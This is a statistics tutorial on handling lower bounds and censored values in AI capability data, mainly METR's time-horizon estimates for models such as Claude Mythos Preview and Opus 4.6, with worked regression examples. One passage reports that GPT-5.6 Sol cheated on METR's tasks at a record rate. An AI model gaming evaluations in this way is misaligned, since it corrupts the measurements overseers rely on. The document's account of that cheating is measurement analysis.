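# Handling right-censored and lower-bound observations in data on AI capabilities and model releases

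## What censored observations are and where they occur in AI data

A censored observation is a measurement that gives only a limit on a quantity. A bathroom scale that stops at 140 kilograms, for example, shows only that a heavier person weighs at least that much. Data on AI progress contain many such observations. In May 2026, METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, as The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reported. Roughly, this means the model can complete half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and perhaps half of much longer ones.

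Someone fitting a trend line could leave that record out, plot it at 16 hours as if METR had measured exactly that, or use a method that treats 16 hours as a lower bound. The choice matters because the true value may be far higher. A LessWrong post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, extrapolated from the model's score on a composite index of benchmarks and estimated 87 hours. This assumes that the index and the time horizon keep moving together, so it is only a guess at the true value. Still, 87 hours is 2.4 doublings above 16 hours, or about 17 months of progress at the pace METR first measured, one doubling about every seven months.

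### Time horizon, benchmark score, frontier and doubling time

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the time horizon. METR first establishes the human time of each task in its suite, the time a skilled person needs for it. For most tasks it pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a falling curve to the passes and failures. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve for a single model as

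ln( p(t) / (1 − p(t)) ) = α − β log₂ t

where p(t) is the probability that the model completes a task of human time t, and β governs how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon at success probability q is the t at which p(t) equals q. At 50% the left side is zero, so the base-2 logarithm of the horizon is α/β. Take t in minutes, α = 4.8 and β = 0.6: the logarithm is 8 and the horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. At 80% the left side is ln 4, about 1.39, and the same arithmetic gives 52 minutes. The 80% horizon is then a fifth of the 50% horizon, which is about the gap Kwa and colleagues found in real models.

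A time horizon of two hours describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model takes, and the model usually finishes them several times faster than a person would. The 50% success rate also doesn't apply to each two-hour task individually. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest.

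A benchmark score is simpler: the share of a test's questions or tasks that a model gets right. It cannot go below 0% or above 100%, while capability has no such limits. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, express the relation with an S-shaped function σ:

score = σ( slope × (capability − difficulty) )

In the middle of the S-curve, a more capable model gets a noticeably higher score. At either end the curve is flat, so even large differences in capability barely change the score. GPT-2 was much more capable than the original GPT, yet both would score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The reasoning models o1 and o3 would both probably get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. Epoch AI, the research institute that maintains the benchmark data used in this work, adds that models improve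 so fast that they spend little time in the middle of the curve on any one test.

A score of 100% is an exact record of test performance but a censored observation of the capability behind it. A test's ceiling is the highest capability it can distinguish from higher ones. Models can reach the ceiling at a score below 100%, because even a perfect model may lose points on faulty questions. The floor can likewise be above 0%, because random guessing on four-option questions earns 25% on average.

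The frontier on a given date is the highest capability that any model has reached by then. Because it is a running maximum, a single lower bound can affect it for a long time. Suppose model A has a horizon of at least 16 hours and model B, released a month later, has a horizon of exactly 20 hours. The frontier after B's release is *at least* 20 hours, because A's horizon might be longer than that.

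Most summaries of progress at the frontier come down to a doubling time, the calendar time in which a quantity doubles. If horizon H grows exponentially, its base-2 logarithm grows in a straight line,

log₂ H = a + b × (release date)

and b counts doublings per unit of time. Say the frontier horizon is 1 hour in month 0 and 8 hours in month 12. The logarithms are 0 and 3, the slope is 3/12 = 0.25 doublings a month, and the doubling time is 1/0.25 = 4 months. (With natural logarithms the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope, a frequent source of slips.) Kwa and colleagues fitted such a line to 13 models released between 2019 and early 2025 and obtained a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. That is a slope of about 1.7 doublings a year. The line needs one number per model, and "at least 16 hours" does not supply one.

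### Censored, truncated and missing values

In the table, y is the true value, L a lower limit and U an upper limit.

| Kind of record | Is the case in the dataset? | What the dataset shows about y |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | yes | its value |
| Right-censored | yes | y is at least L |
| Left-censored | yes | y is at most U |
| Interval-censored | yes | y lies between L and U |
| Missing | yes | nothing |
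| Truncated | no | nothing, not even that the case exists |

The Mythos record is right-censored, and its lower bound L is 16 hours.

Left-censoring occurred at the other end of the same chart. The shortest tasks in HCAST, the largest part of METR's original suite, take people about a minute, and models from before 2023, such as GPT-2 and GPT-3, failed everything longer than that. With those tasks alone, an analyst could say only that GPT-3's horizon was below roughly one minute. Kwa and colleagues then wrote 66 very short tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, some of which take a person under two seconds. The censoring came from the lack of short tasks, so adding them let the researchers give the early models actual values instead of upper bounds.

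OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which reports how often coding agents complete the company's research tasks unaided, provides an example of interval-censoring. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would need two to four hours of human work, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would need four to eight. The task times are interval-censored because readers know only the band each one falls in. Each band is one doubling wide, so placing every task at its band's midpoint on a base-2 log scale, about 2.8 hours for the lower band, misplaces none by more than half a doubling, provided the time estimates put it in the right band.

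An interval-censored value lies between its limits by definition, which distinguishes those limits from a confidence interval. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval that Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives as 5 to 66 hours. This is a point estimate with a large error, and the true horizon may lie outside the interval. In practice, censoring and estimation error do occur together. Lee explains that the upper end is so high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left few failures to limit the estimate.

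Truncation is harder to deal with because it leaves no trace in the data. METR's public chart includes a model only after its release, so a model that a company keeps for internal use doesn't appear at all, even as a lower bound. thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that this changed the apparent trend in data on Anthropic's models. Someone looking only at the public models could argue that progress had kept its old pace apart from one jump at Mythos, but in thezvi's view that argument fails once the internal models are added.

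Plain missing data falls between the two. After its May 2026 update, METR's page listed three recent models that had no time horizon yet: Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5. Their release dates are public, so they belong in the dataset, but METR had published neither a value nor a limit for them. METR attributes such gaps to its limited capacity, which would make them fairly harmless to a trend. But it also says it tends to prioritize evaluations that bear on the risks of autonomous AI, so the models it measures are probably not a random sample of those released.

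The same model can move from one row of the table to another as analysts learn more about it. While outsiders don't know that a company has an unreleased model, the case is truncated, and the dataset has no entry for a statistical method to use. If an outsider learns only that the model exists, the analyst can add it to the dataset with a missing value. If the company then states that the model outperforms its best public one, whose horizon is 12 hours, the value becomes right-censored at 12 hours (assuming that "outperforms" refers to the same kind of task).

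### Where the problem arises in AI data

Incomplete values turn up in four parts of the record: measurements of capability, human task times, durations, and data on releases and computing power.

In capability measurements, censoring comes from the ceiling of the task suite. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original time-horizon calculation took people eight hours or less. Such a suite works well for a model with a one-hour horizon, which passes many tasks and fails many others, but poorly for a model that passes nearly all of them. Longer tasks raise the ceiling, but someone has to write them and pay people to attempt them, and models keep improving in the meantime. METR's latest update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), describes capabilities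 as "getting harder to measure".

Some of the human task times that METR uses as a scale for measuring models are also censored. If a professional gives up on a task after three hours, the task would have taken that person more than three hours, so the time is right-censored. Kwa and colleagues had roughly 460 human attempts at HCAST tasks and used the 286 successful ones. (Not all of the others are censored times, because some were excluded for other reasons, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.) Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks in METR's later suite of 228 have no usable measurement at all, so an expert's value is used instead. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that taking the failed attempts into account raises the models' horizons by 28 to 47%, which is between a third and somewhat over half of a doubling, but changes doubling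 times by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This is expected if the correction is of similar size for all models, since it then raises the trend line without changing its slope.

Durations are right-censored when data collection ends before the event being timed has happened. Suppose a company released a closed model on 1 March, and by 1 December no open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) had matched it. The catch-up lag is at least nine months. The useful life of a benchmark can be censored in the same way. Ho and colleagues observe that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. A benchmark that still separates the best models after 20 months has a useful life of at least 20 months. These bounds rise by a day for each day that passes without the event, whereas a lower bound of 16 hours on a model's time horizon doesn't change until someone tests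 the model on harder tasks.

A duration with an unknown *start* date is also right-censored, although many people would call it left-censored because the gap is on the left of the timeline. METR tested the early version of Mythos in March 2026 and listed the result on 8 May. An analyst who knows only that this version existed by the end of March can say that at least 38 days passed between its completion and the listing. The label depends on which side of the *value* is unbounded, and here that is the upper side.

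Records of releases and computing power have all these defects. A developer may say that a training run used more than a certain number of operations, which is a lower bound, or publish no figure, which leaves a missing value. If it never announces the model, the run is absent from public databases.

### Where the methods come from

Daniel Bernoulli's 1766 analysis of smallpox deaths was one of the first attempts to deal with censored data. Medicine went on to develop the largest body of methods for it, known as survival analysis. A patient who is alive when a study ends has survived for at least the length of the follow-up. Discarding such patients, or counting them as dying on the last day, would make the disease look deadlier than it is. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard way of estimating a survival curve from such data in 1958.

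In the same year, the economist James Tobin studied household spending on durable goods. Many households spent nothing on them in a given year, so an ordinary straight-line fit on income described the data poorly. Tobin assumed that households had an underlying inclination to buy, and that a zero could reflect a weak inclination or a very weak one. The zeros were accurate, just as a benchmark score of 100% is, but they didn't show how weak the inclination was.

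In astronomy and environmental science, censoring comes from the limits of instruments. If a telescope fails to detect an object, astronomers know only an upper limit on its brightness, and a laboratory may report that the arsenic in a water sample is "below the detection limit". These values are left-censored, whereas the AI values that cause the most trouble today are right-censored, but the same mathematics applies with the sign of the scale reversed. The medical methods are the closest match for catch-up lags and benchmark lifetimes, while fitting a trend line through time horizons with a ceiling is more like Tobin's regression and the chemists' work with detection limits.

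## How a capability measurement becomes a lower bound, and how to record it

METR's figure of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview came from the same procedure that gives most models a point estimate. The procedure produces a lower bound when a model fails too few of the longest tasks to constrain the fitted curve.

### From passes and failures to a time horizon

A model attempts each task in METR's suite six times according to METR's time-horizon page, or typically eight times according to METR's 2026 note on its modelling choices. Each run counts as a pass or a failure. Reviewers then check whether the model cheated and whether it had enough tokens to finish.

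METR fits a curve to each model separately. In the notation of the modelling note, slightly rearranged, the probability that a model passes a task of human time t is

p = 1 / ( 1 + (t/h)^β )

When t equals h the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% horizon, and β is again the steepness. (This is the logistic curve given earlier with natural logarithms in place of base-2 ones, so a β of 0.6 there becomes 0.87 here.) Solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

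horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80%, the bracketed term is 1/4. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, roughly what METR's fit to Claude Opus 4.6 implies, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6) hours, or about 71 minutes.

METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. The suite's roughly 230 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. METR computes the confidence interval with a bootstrap. It redraws families at random with repeats allowed, then tasks within them, then attempts, refits the curve each time, and takes the middle 95% of the refitted horizons. This treats the human times as exact, and ErnestScribbler found that allowing for their uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%.

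### Why a model that passes everything has no finite estimate

Suppose a model attempts five tasks once each, with lengths of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. With β fixed at 1 to simplify the arithmetic, the chance of a pass is h/(h + t). The table gives the probability of two possible results for different values of h.

| Candidate h | Passes all five | Passes four, fails the 16-hour task |
|---|---|---|
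| 16 hours | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 21 hours | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 64 hours | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 1,024 hours | 0.97 | 0.02 |

If the model passes everything, a larger h always explains the result better, and there is no best value. Fitting software won't usually return infinity. It will stop at some very large number that depends on its settings, and an analyst who copies that number into a dataset has recorded an artefact. A single failure on the 16-hour task gives the probability a peak, at about 21 hours. (With β free as well, a sudden drop anywhere between 8 and 16 hours would fit that second result perfectly, which makes the horizon interval-censored.)

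Real models near the top of the suite do fail some tasks, but a bootstrap redraw can omit all of those failures, leaving it with no finite horizon. If all of a model's failures lie in three of 80 families, about 4.7% of the redraws will contain none of the three. A 95% interval cuts off only the top 2.5%, so its upper end is infinite too. With failures in four families, the share falls to 1.7% and the upper end is finite, though possibly enormous.

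This is roughly what happened to Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the model's wide interval more exactly as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the suite has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and that the human times for the very long tasks are more often guesses. Joel Becker, also of METR, told Lee that adding or removing one task might have moved the model's estimate, then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

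### The Mythos record

METR's 95% interval for the early Mythos version runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks in the suite were 16 hours or longer, and none took people more than 30 hours. When METR added the model to its chart on 8 May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite.

The 16 hours seems to mark the end of the range in which METR trusts its suite. The data don't rule out lower values, because the interval reaches down to 8.5 hours. A strict lower bound, such as the time at which a human tester gives up, would exclude them. The Mythos record is better described as a noisy estimate, apparently above 16 hours, that METR chose to report as a bound.

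To see whether five tasks could have supported a strict bound, suppose that all five take exactly 16 hours and are independent. The one-sided 95% lower limit on the success rate is the rate at which a result at least this good would occur 5% of the time. For five passes out of five, that rate, p, satisfies p⁵ = 0.05.

| Passes out of five | Lower limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.55 |
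| 4 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.19 |

Because success falls with task length, a success rate above 50% at 16 hours means a 50% horizon above 16 hours. Showing this with one-sided 95% confidence requires passing all five tasks. Five is also the smallest number of tasks that can show it, since four passes out of four give a lower limit of 0.47. The lower end of an ordinary two-sided 95% interval is a stricter, 97.5% limit, which is 0.48 even after five passes out of five. METR's fit also uses hundreds of results from shorter tasks, so its interval doesn't depend on these five alone, but the shorter tasks affect the estimate at 16 hours through the assumed shape of the curve.

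Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more tasks, because further runs at the same task add little information about other tasks of that length. Suppose the model attempts each of the five tasks six times, always passing four of them and always failing the fifth. The proper lower limit is close to the 0.34 for four tasks out of five. Treating the 30 runs as independent gives 24 passes and a lower limit of 0.64, which wrongly looks like good evidence for a horizon above 16 hours. METR's bootstrap guards against this mistake by resampling task families and tasks as well as runs.

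### Three ways to code the same record

An analyst who wants to include Mythos in a trend fit can treat the record as right-censored at either 16 hours or 8.5 hours, or use the full likelihood.

If the record is censored at 16 hours, its likelihood term is the probability, under the trend, of a value of 16 hours or more. A trend line far below 16 hours at that date therefore fits badly, while any line well above it fits about equally well. This is defensible if the vertical axis shows METR's *estimate* and the scatter around the trend includes measurement error. But it would be wrong to conclude from this that the true horizon, or the frontier, was certainly at least 16 hours.

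Censoring at 8.5 is the cautious choice for claims about the true horizon, but it puts the bound 0.9 doublings below 16, which is about six months of progress at one doubling every seven months. It also discards the upper end of the interval. An analyst who censors at 8.5 and then adds a term for measurement error counts the same uncertainty twice.

Using the full likelihood avoids picking a threshold. Each candidate horizon is weighted by how probable it makes the model's actual passes and failures, so 10 hours stays possible, 25 hours may be more likely, and the weight on very high values falls gradually or not at all. This requires the individual results. If only the interval is available, a normal distribution on the log scale can roughly approximate the likelihood. The interval's ends, 8.5 and 55 hours, have base-2 logarithms of 3.09 and 5.78, so the centre is 4.43, or about 22 hours,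 and the standard deviation is 2.69/3.92 = 0.69 doublings. About a quarter of that distribution lies below 16 hours.

The stand-in may be unreliable. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives a centre of 19 hours, compared with METR's estimate of 12, because the interval extends much further above the estimate than below it. If the Mythos interval is lopsided in the same way, 22 hours is too high and more than a quarter of the probability lies below 16 hours.

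The full likelihood is the best of the three when the run data are available. If only the published summary is available, censoring at 16 with a realistic error term seems reasonable for fitting a trend, and a second fit with censoring at 8.5 shows how much the trend depends on the censoring point.

### Ceilings outside the task suite

Saturated benchmark scores give lower bounds on capability without any curve fitting. MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to computer science, has errors in around 6.5% of its questions, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. According to Lee, frontier models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the result.

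The analyst has to decide which scores count as being at the ceiling. On a 200-question test with the same share of faulty questions, the standard error of a score near 93% is √(0.93 × 0.07 / 200), or about 1.8 percentage points. Any score above roughly 89% is within two standard errors of the 93% maximum, and the analyst should treat the capability behind it as right-censored. Fixing that threshold before looking at the scores keeps the analyst from calling a result saturated only when it doesn't fit the trend.

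Token budgets can also cut a measurement short. METR's runs stop at a token and time limit. Suppose a model attempts an eight-hour task six times, and two runs pass, one fails and three hit the limit while the model is still working. Without the limit, between two and five runs would have passed, so the success rate would have been between 33% and 83%. Counting the three unfinished runs as failures gives a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens. It also gives an exact result for what the model can do within the budget, which is what matters for some purposes, such as comparing models at equal cost.

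In a loose sense, every capability measurement is a lower bound, because the model might have scored higher with better tools or instructions. But if every record were coded as a lower bound, the data would set no upper limit on the trend line. It makes more sense to define the quantity as performance under a stated setup and to code a result as censored only when the run or test hit an identifiable limit.

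Cheating causes the largest disagreements. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating at a higher rate than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent setup. The result depends almost entirely on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
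| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The first and last figures are more than four and a half doublings apart, and METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours. If a model cheats mostly when it is stuck, discarding these runs also removes many that would have been failures, which raises the estimated horizon.

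Counting cheating as failure gives something closer to a lower bound, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Even then, it may not be a lower bound, because extra passes can reduce the horizon estimated from METR's curve. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with passes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper. Extra passes on long tasks should raise the horizon, and much of the missing information on Sol was on long tasks. Benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend also led METR to think that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, which makes 270 hours hard to believe.

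### Why the 80% horizon can still be measured

After the Mythos result, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had "broken" METR's graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this a red herring in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*. He argued that the tasks may be too easy for Mythos at a 50% success rate, but that they leave plenty of headroom at 80% and more at 95%.

Suppose a model passes 80% of two-hour tasks, a length at which the suite has many tasks. Under the formula, a curve with h = 8.5 hours and β = 0.96 and a curve with h = 55 hours and β = 0.42 both pass through that point. They have the same 80% horizon, but their 50% horizons are at opposite ends of the Mythos interval. At 16 hours, the first curve predicts 35% success and the second 63%. On five tasks, that is the difference between about two passes and about three, which is too small to detect. An analyst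 can therefore have a usable value at 80% and only a bound at 50% for the same model.

An 80% series can help estimate growth while the 50% series is censored, although it doesn't fix the 50% figure, which Wildeford was right to say METR could no longer measure properly. METR reports very similar trends for the two series. They have the same doubling time as long as β stays constant, because the 80% horizon is then a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. If newer models have flatter curves, the 80% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon.

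Headroom at a higher success rate does not guarantee an accurate horizon estimate. For the curve with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the 95% horizon is about five minutes and the 99% horizon is about 20 seconds. METR says that measuring the 99% horizon accurately would take many more very short tasks, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even at 80%, reasonable alternative curves raise the horizons of recent models by up to 100%, according to METR's modelling note.

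### What to record

If a dataset stores only "16", its users can't tell that the value is a lower bound. If it stores ">16" in a column of numbers, that information will probably be lost later, when someone's software drops the symbol or reads the cell as missing. The direction of the bound therefore needs its own column. The table shows three of the records discussed above in a form that lets an analyst use any of the codings.

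| Field | Claude Mythos Preview (early) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 50% time horizon | 50% time horizon | 50% time horizon |
| Value | 16 hours | 11.3 hours | 12 hours |
| Direction | at least | at least, with cheating scored as failure | point estimate |
| Reason for bound | too few long tasks | disputed runs | none |
| 95% interval | 8.5 to 55 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
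| Test version | Time Horizon 1.1 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Time Horizon 1.1, corrected fit |
| Date of result | tested March 2026, listed 8 May 2026 | 26 June 2026 | listed 20 February 2026, corrected 3 March 2026 |

The confidence interval must stay separate from the limits of a censored value. If someone enters 8.5 and 55 as the limits of an interval-censored observation, the software will treat every horizon outside that range as impossible. Sol's record should also include the two alternative estimates in a notes field, since a later analyst may not accept METR's scoring rule.

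The reason for a bound indicates what could remove it. Longer tasks could help with Mythos, a bigger budget could help with runs that ran out of tokens, and a new scoring decision or a rerun could help with Sol. The reason also helps in judging whether the censoring is non-informative. That assumption is fairly safe for a ceiling set before the test, but less safe for disputed runs, because their number depends on how the model behaved.

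Versions of a test can differ more than their names suggest. In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its original suite of 170 tasks with one of 228, changed the human time estimates for 26 existing tasks, and raised the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A bound from the old suite and a value from the new one are therefore not on quite the same scale. The analysis can also change while the tasks stay the same, as the corrected fit for Opus 4.6 shows. The model's release date belongs in a further column because trend lines use that date.

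A better measurement should be added as a new row, and the old row should be kept. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR's November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. If a retest on such tasks gives Mythos a finite value, the old row will still show what an analyst could have known in May, and comparing the two rows will show how far the bound was from the later estimate.

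## What goes wrong when bounds are dropped or treated as exact

An invented example with a known right answer shows how much error results from deleting a lower bound or treating it as exact.

### Seven models and an eight-hour ceiling

Suppose a developer releases a model every four months for two years. The first has a time horizon of half an hour, and the horizon doubles with every release. The test can't measure horizons above 8 hours but is otherwise perfectly accurate.

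| Release month | True horizon | Base-2 logarithm of hours | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 hours | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 hour | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 hours | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 4 hours | 2 | 2 |
| 16 | 8 hours | 3 | 3 |
| 20 | 16 hours | 4 | at least 3 |
| 24 | 32 hours | 5 | at least 3 |

An ordinary least-squares regression, the usual way to fit a straight line, has the slope

b = Σ (x − x̄) y / Σ (x − x̄)²

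where x is the release month, x̄ is the average month and y is the logarithm. Here x̄ is 12, so the distances from the average run from −12 to 12 in steps of 4, and their squares add up to 448. With the true values, the top of the fraction is 112. The slope is 112/448 = 0.25 doublings a month, which is the correct doubling time of 4 months.

An analyst who enters 3 for each of the last two models gets a numerator of 80 instead. The slope falls to 80/448 = 0.179, and the doubling time rises to 5.6 months. Extrapolating increases the error. A year after the last release, the true trend reaches 256 hours, while the fitted line reaches 58.

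The analyst would see no sign of the problem in the usual regression output. The line explains 91% of the variation in the records, which most people would call a good fit. The 95% confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 4.1 to 8.8 months, which just excludes the true value. More data of the same kind makes the estimate worse. If an eighth model follows in month 28 and also scores "at least 3", the estimated doubling time rises to 6.7 months. Someone who looked at only the latest four records would see a row of 3s and might conclude that progress had stopped.

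### Why late bounds do the most damage

Call the amount by which a record falls below the true value its shortfall, s. Each recorded value is then y − s, and putting that into the formula for the slope gives

recorded slope = true-value slope − Σ (x − x̄) s / Σ (x − x̄)²

The last term is the bias. In the example, the shortfalls are 1 doubling in month 20 and 2 doublings in month 24, so the bias is −(8 × 1 + 12 × 2)/448 = −0.071. This accounts for the full difference between 0.25 and 0.179.

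Each shortfall changes the slope in proportion to how far the model's release is from the average date, month 12. A shortfall of one doubling in month 24 lowers the slope by 12/448, or 0.027 doublings per month. The same shortfall in month 12 lowers the whole line without changing the slope, and in month 0 it makes the slope too steep. Ceilings distort the slope so much in AI data because the strongest models tend to be the latest. The shortfalls also tend to grow with time, since the test stays the same while the models improve.

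Treating upper bounds as exact at the start of a series also flattens the fitted line. Suppose an analyst had entered GPT-2's horizon as one minute because it failed every task longer than that. METR later used very short tasks to estimate the horizon at about two seconds, so the entry would have been almost five doublings too high. The shortfall is negative because the entry is too high, and x − x̄ is negative because the release is early, so their product is positive and the slope is again biased downward.

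### Dropping records

Whether deletion causes bias depends on the rule for deleting. In the example, if an analyst leaves out every model released after month 16, whatever its result, the five remaining records give a slope of exactly 0.25. With noisy measurements, though, the standard error of the slope would be about 1.7 times as large, because the squared distances from the average month add up to 160 instead of 448. The estimate also describes only the period up to month 16 and can't show whether growth changed afterwards.

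The cutoff date must not depend on which models did well. If measurements are noisy, the cutoff should also come somewhat before the trend reaches the ceiling. The model from month 16 has a true horizon right at the ceiling, so noise would push its measured horizon above the ceiling about half the time.

Removing only the models that hit the ceiling biases the remaining results downward, because a model near the ceiling is more likely to stay in the dataset when noise lowers its result. Suppose measurement noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings. A model whose expected result is exactly at the ceiling stays only when its noise is negative. The average of the negative half of that distribution is −0.5 × √(2/π), so the results that remain for such models are on average 0.4 doublings too low, and a true value of 8 hours is typically recorded as about 6.

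For other models, if the expected result is d standard deviations above the ceiling, the average error of a surviving record is −0.5 × φ(d)/(1 − Φ(d)), where φ(d) is the height of the standard normal curve at d and Φ(d) is the area under the curve to the left of d.

| Expected result | Chance that the record survives | Average error if it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 doubling below the ceiling | 98% | −0.03 doublings |
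| 0.5 doublings below | 84% | −0.14 |
| At the ceiling | 50% | −0.40 |
| 0.5 doublings above | 16% | −0.76 |
| 1 doubling above | 2% | −1.19 |

If the model from month 16 stays in the dataset with a typical error of −0.4 and the last two models drop out, the fitted slope is about 0.23 and the doubling time is about 4.3 months, which is much closer to the truth than 5.6 months. The bias can be worse in a dataset with many models near the ceiling, because more of the surviving records will have negative errors. Selective dropping also turns censored records into truncated ones, so later users of the dataset can't tell that anything is missing.

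Dropping a bound can also distort a frontier series, which follows the running maximum. Without Claude Mythos Preview, the highest time horizon on METR's public record stays at Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours from February 2026 until at least June, when METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol 11.3 hours under its standard scoring. A chart of the frontier would show no progress for those four months, even though METR had tested a model in that period that it believed was better.

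### Substituting a chosen value

An analyst might also replace a bound with a guess. Chemists have often entered half the detection limit when a substance was too scarce to measure. For a value above a measurement ceiling, the equivalent is to enter some multiple of the bound. In the seven-model example, the result depends heavily on the multiple.

| Value entered for the last two models | Doubling time |
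|---|---|
| 8 hours (the bound itself) | 5.6 months |
| 16 hours (twice the bound) | 4.5 months |
| 24 hours (three times) | 4.0 months |
| 32 hours (four times) | 3.7 months |
| 64 hours (eight times) | 3.2 months |

Tripling the bound gives the right answer here only because growth continued at the old pace. If growth had almost stopped after month 16, leaving the last two models just above 8 hours, the analyst would have seen the same seven records, and the best multiple would have been about one. If the horizon had doubled every two months from then on, the last two models would have reached 32 and 128 hours, and the records would still have been the same. So choosing a multiple means assuming how fast the last models improved, which is a large part of what the analyst is trying to find out.

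Another measure of the same model can give a better-informed guess. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Among earlier models, these scores explain more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons (R² > 0.99). The paper predicts a horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos, 1.1 doublings below the 87 hours that *Over eight months of progress in two* derived from the same type of index.

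The high R² comes from models that METR could measure, so it can't show that the relation still holds above the ceiling. If an analyst enters 40.3 hours as a data point and then finds that time horizons are accelerating, the latest part of that trend comes from the index rather than from measured time horizons. It would be more informative to report the prediction separately, so that a harder test could confirm or refute it.

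Entering the upper end of the confidence interval is harder to defend. Doing this only for the censored models raises only the latest values, so the slope will usually be too steep. The upper end also depends on how many long tasks the suite has. When METR retested Claude Opus 4.5 on its enlarged suite in January 2026, the point estimate rose from 4.8 to 5.3 hours, but the upper end fell from 21 hours to 12. An analyst using upper ends would have recorded the model as almost a full doubling weaker after METR measured it more precisely.

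### Reading too much into a high estimate

An analyst can also err in the other direction by accepting a point estimate above the ceiling as a measurement. In the seven-model example, suppose the software returns 128 hours for the last model instead of its true 32, and the analyst enters the correct value for the model before it. The last model's shortfall is then −2 doublings, so the slope rises by 12 × 2/448 to 0.304 doublings per month, and the doubling time falls to 3.3 months.

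These errors are not rare near a ceiling. In the earlier five-task example, a model with a true horizon of 16 hours had a 22% chance of passing all five tasks, which would produce a meaninglessly high horizon estimate.

Lee reports that David Rein of METR wrote of the organisation's estimates, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact, which seems the right reading of the Opus 4.6 result taken alone. But discounting high estimates as noise while accepting low ones near the ceiling as solid would be a mistake, because it is a form of selective dropping. A rule fixed in advance, such as coding every estimate above 16 hours as "at least 16", removes the need to judge each result after seeing it.

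### How far the Mythos record moves METR's trend

The real series has only one official bound so far, so the error from dropping it or treating it as exact can be calculated directly. The table lists METR's published 50% horizons for record-setting models released since 2024. If two models set records in the same month, it includes only the higher horizon. Months are counted from May 2024.

| Model | Month | Horizon in minutes | Base-2 logarithm |
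|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 6 | 2.58 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (old) | 1 | 11 | 3.46 |
| o1-preview | 4 | 19 | 4.25 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 5 | 20 | 4.32 |
| o1 | 7 | 38 | 5.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 60 | 5.91 |
| o3 | 11 | 121 | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 15 | 214 | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18 | 320 | 8.32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19 | 394 | 8.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 | 719 | 9.49 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 23 | at least 960 | at least 9.91 |

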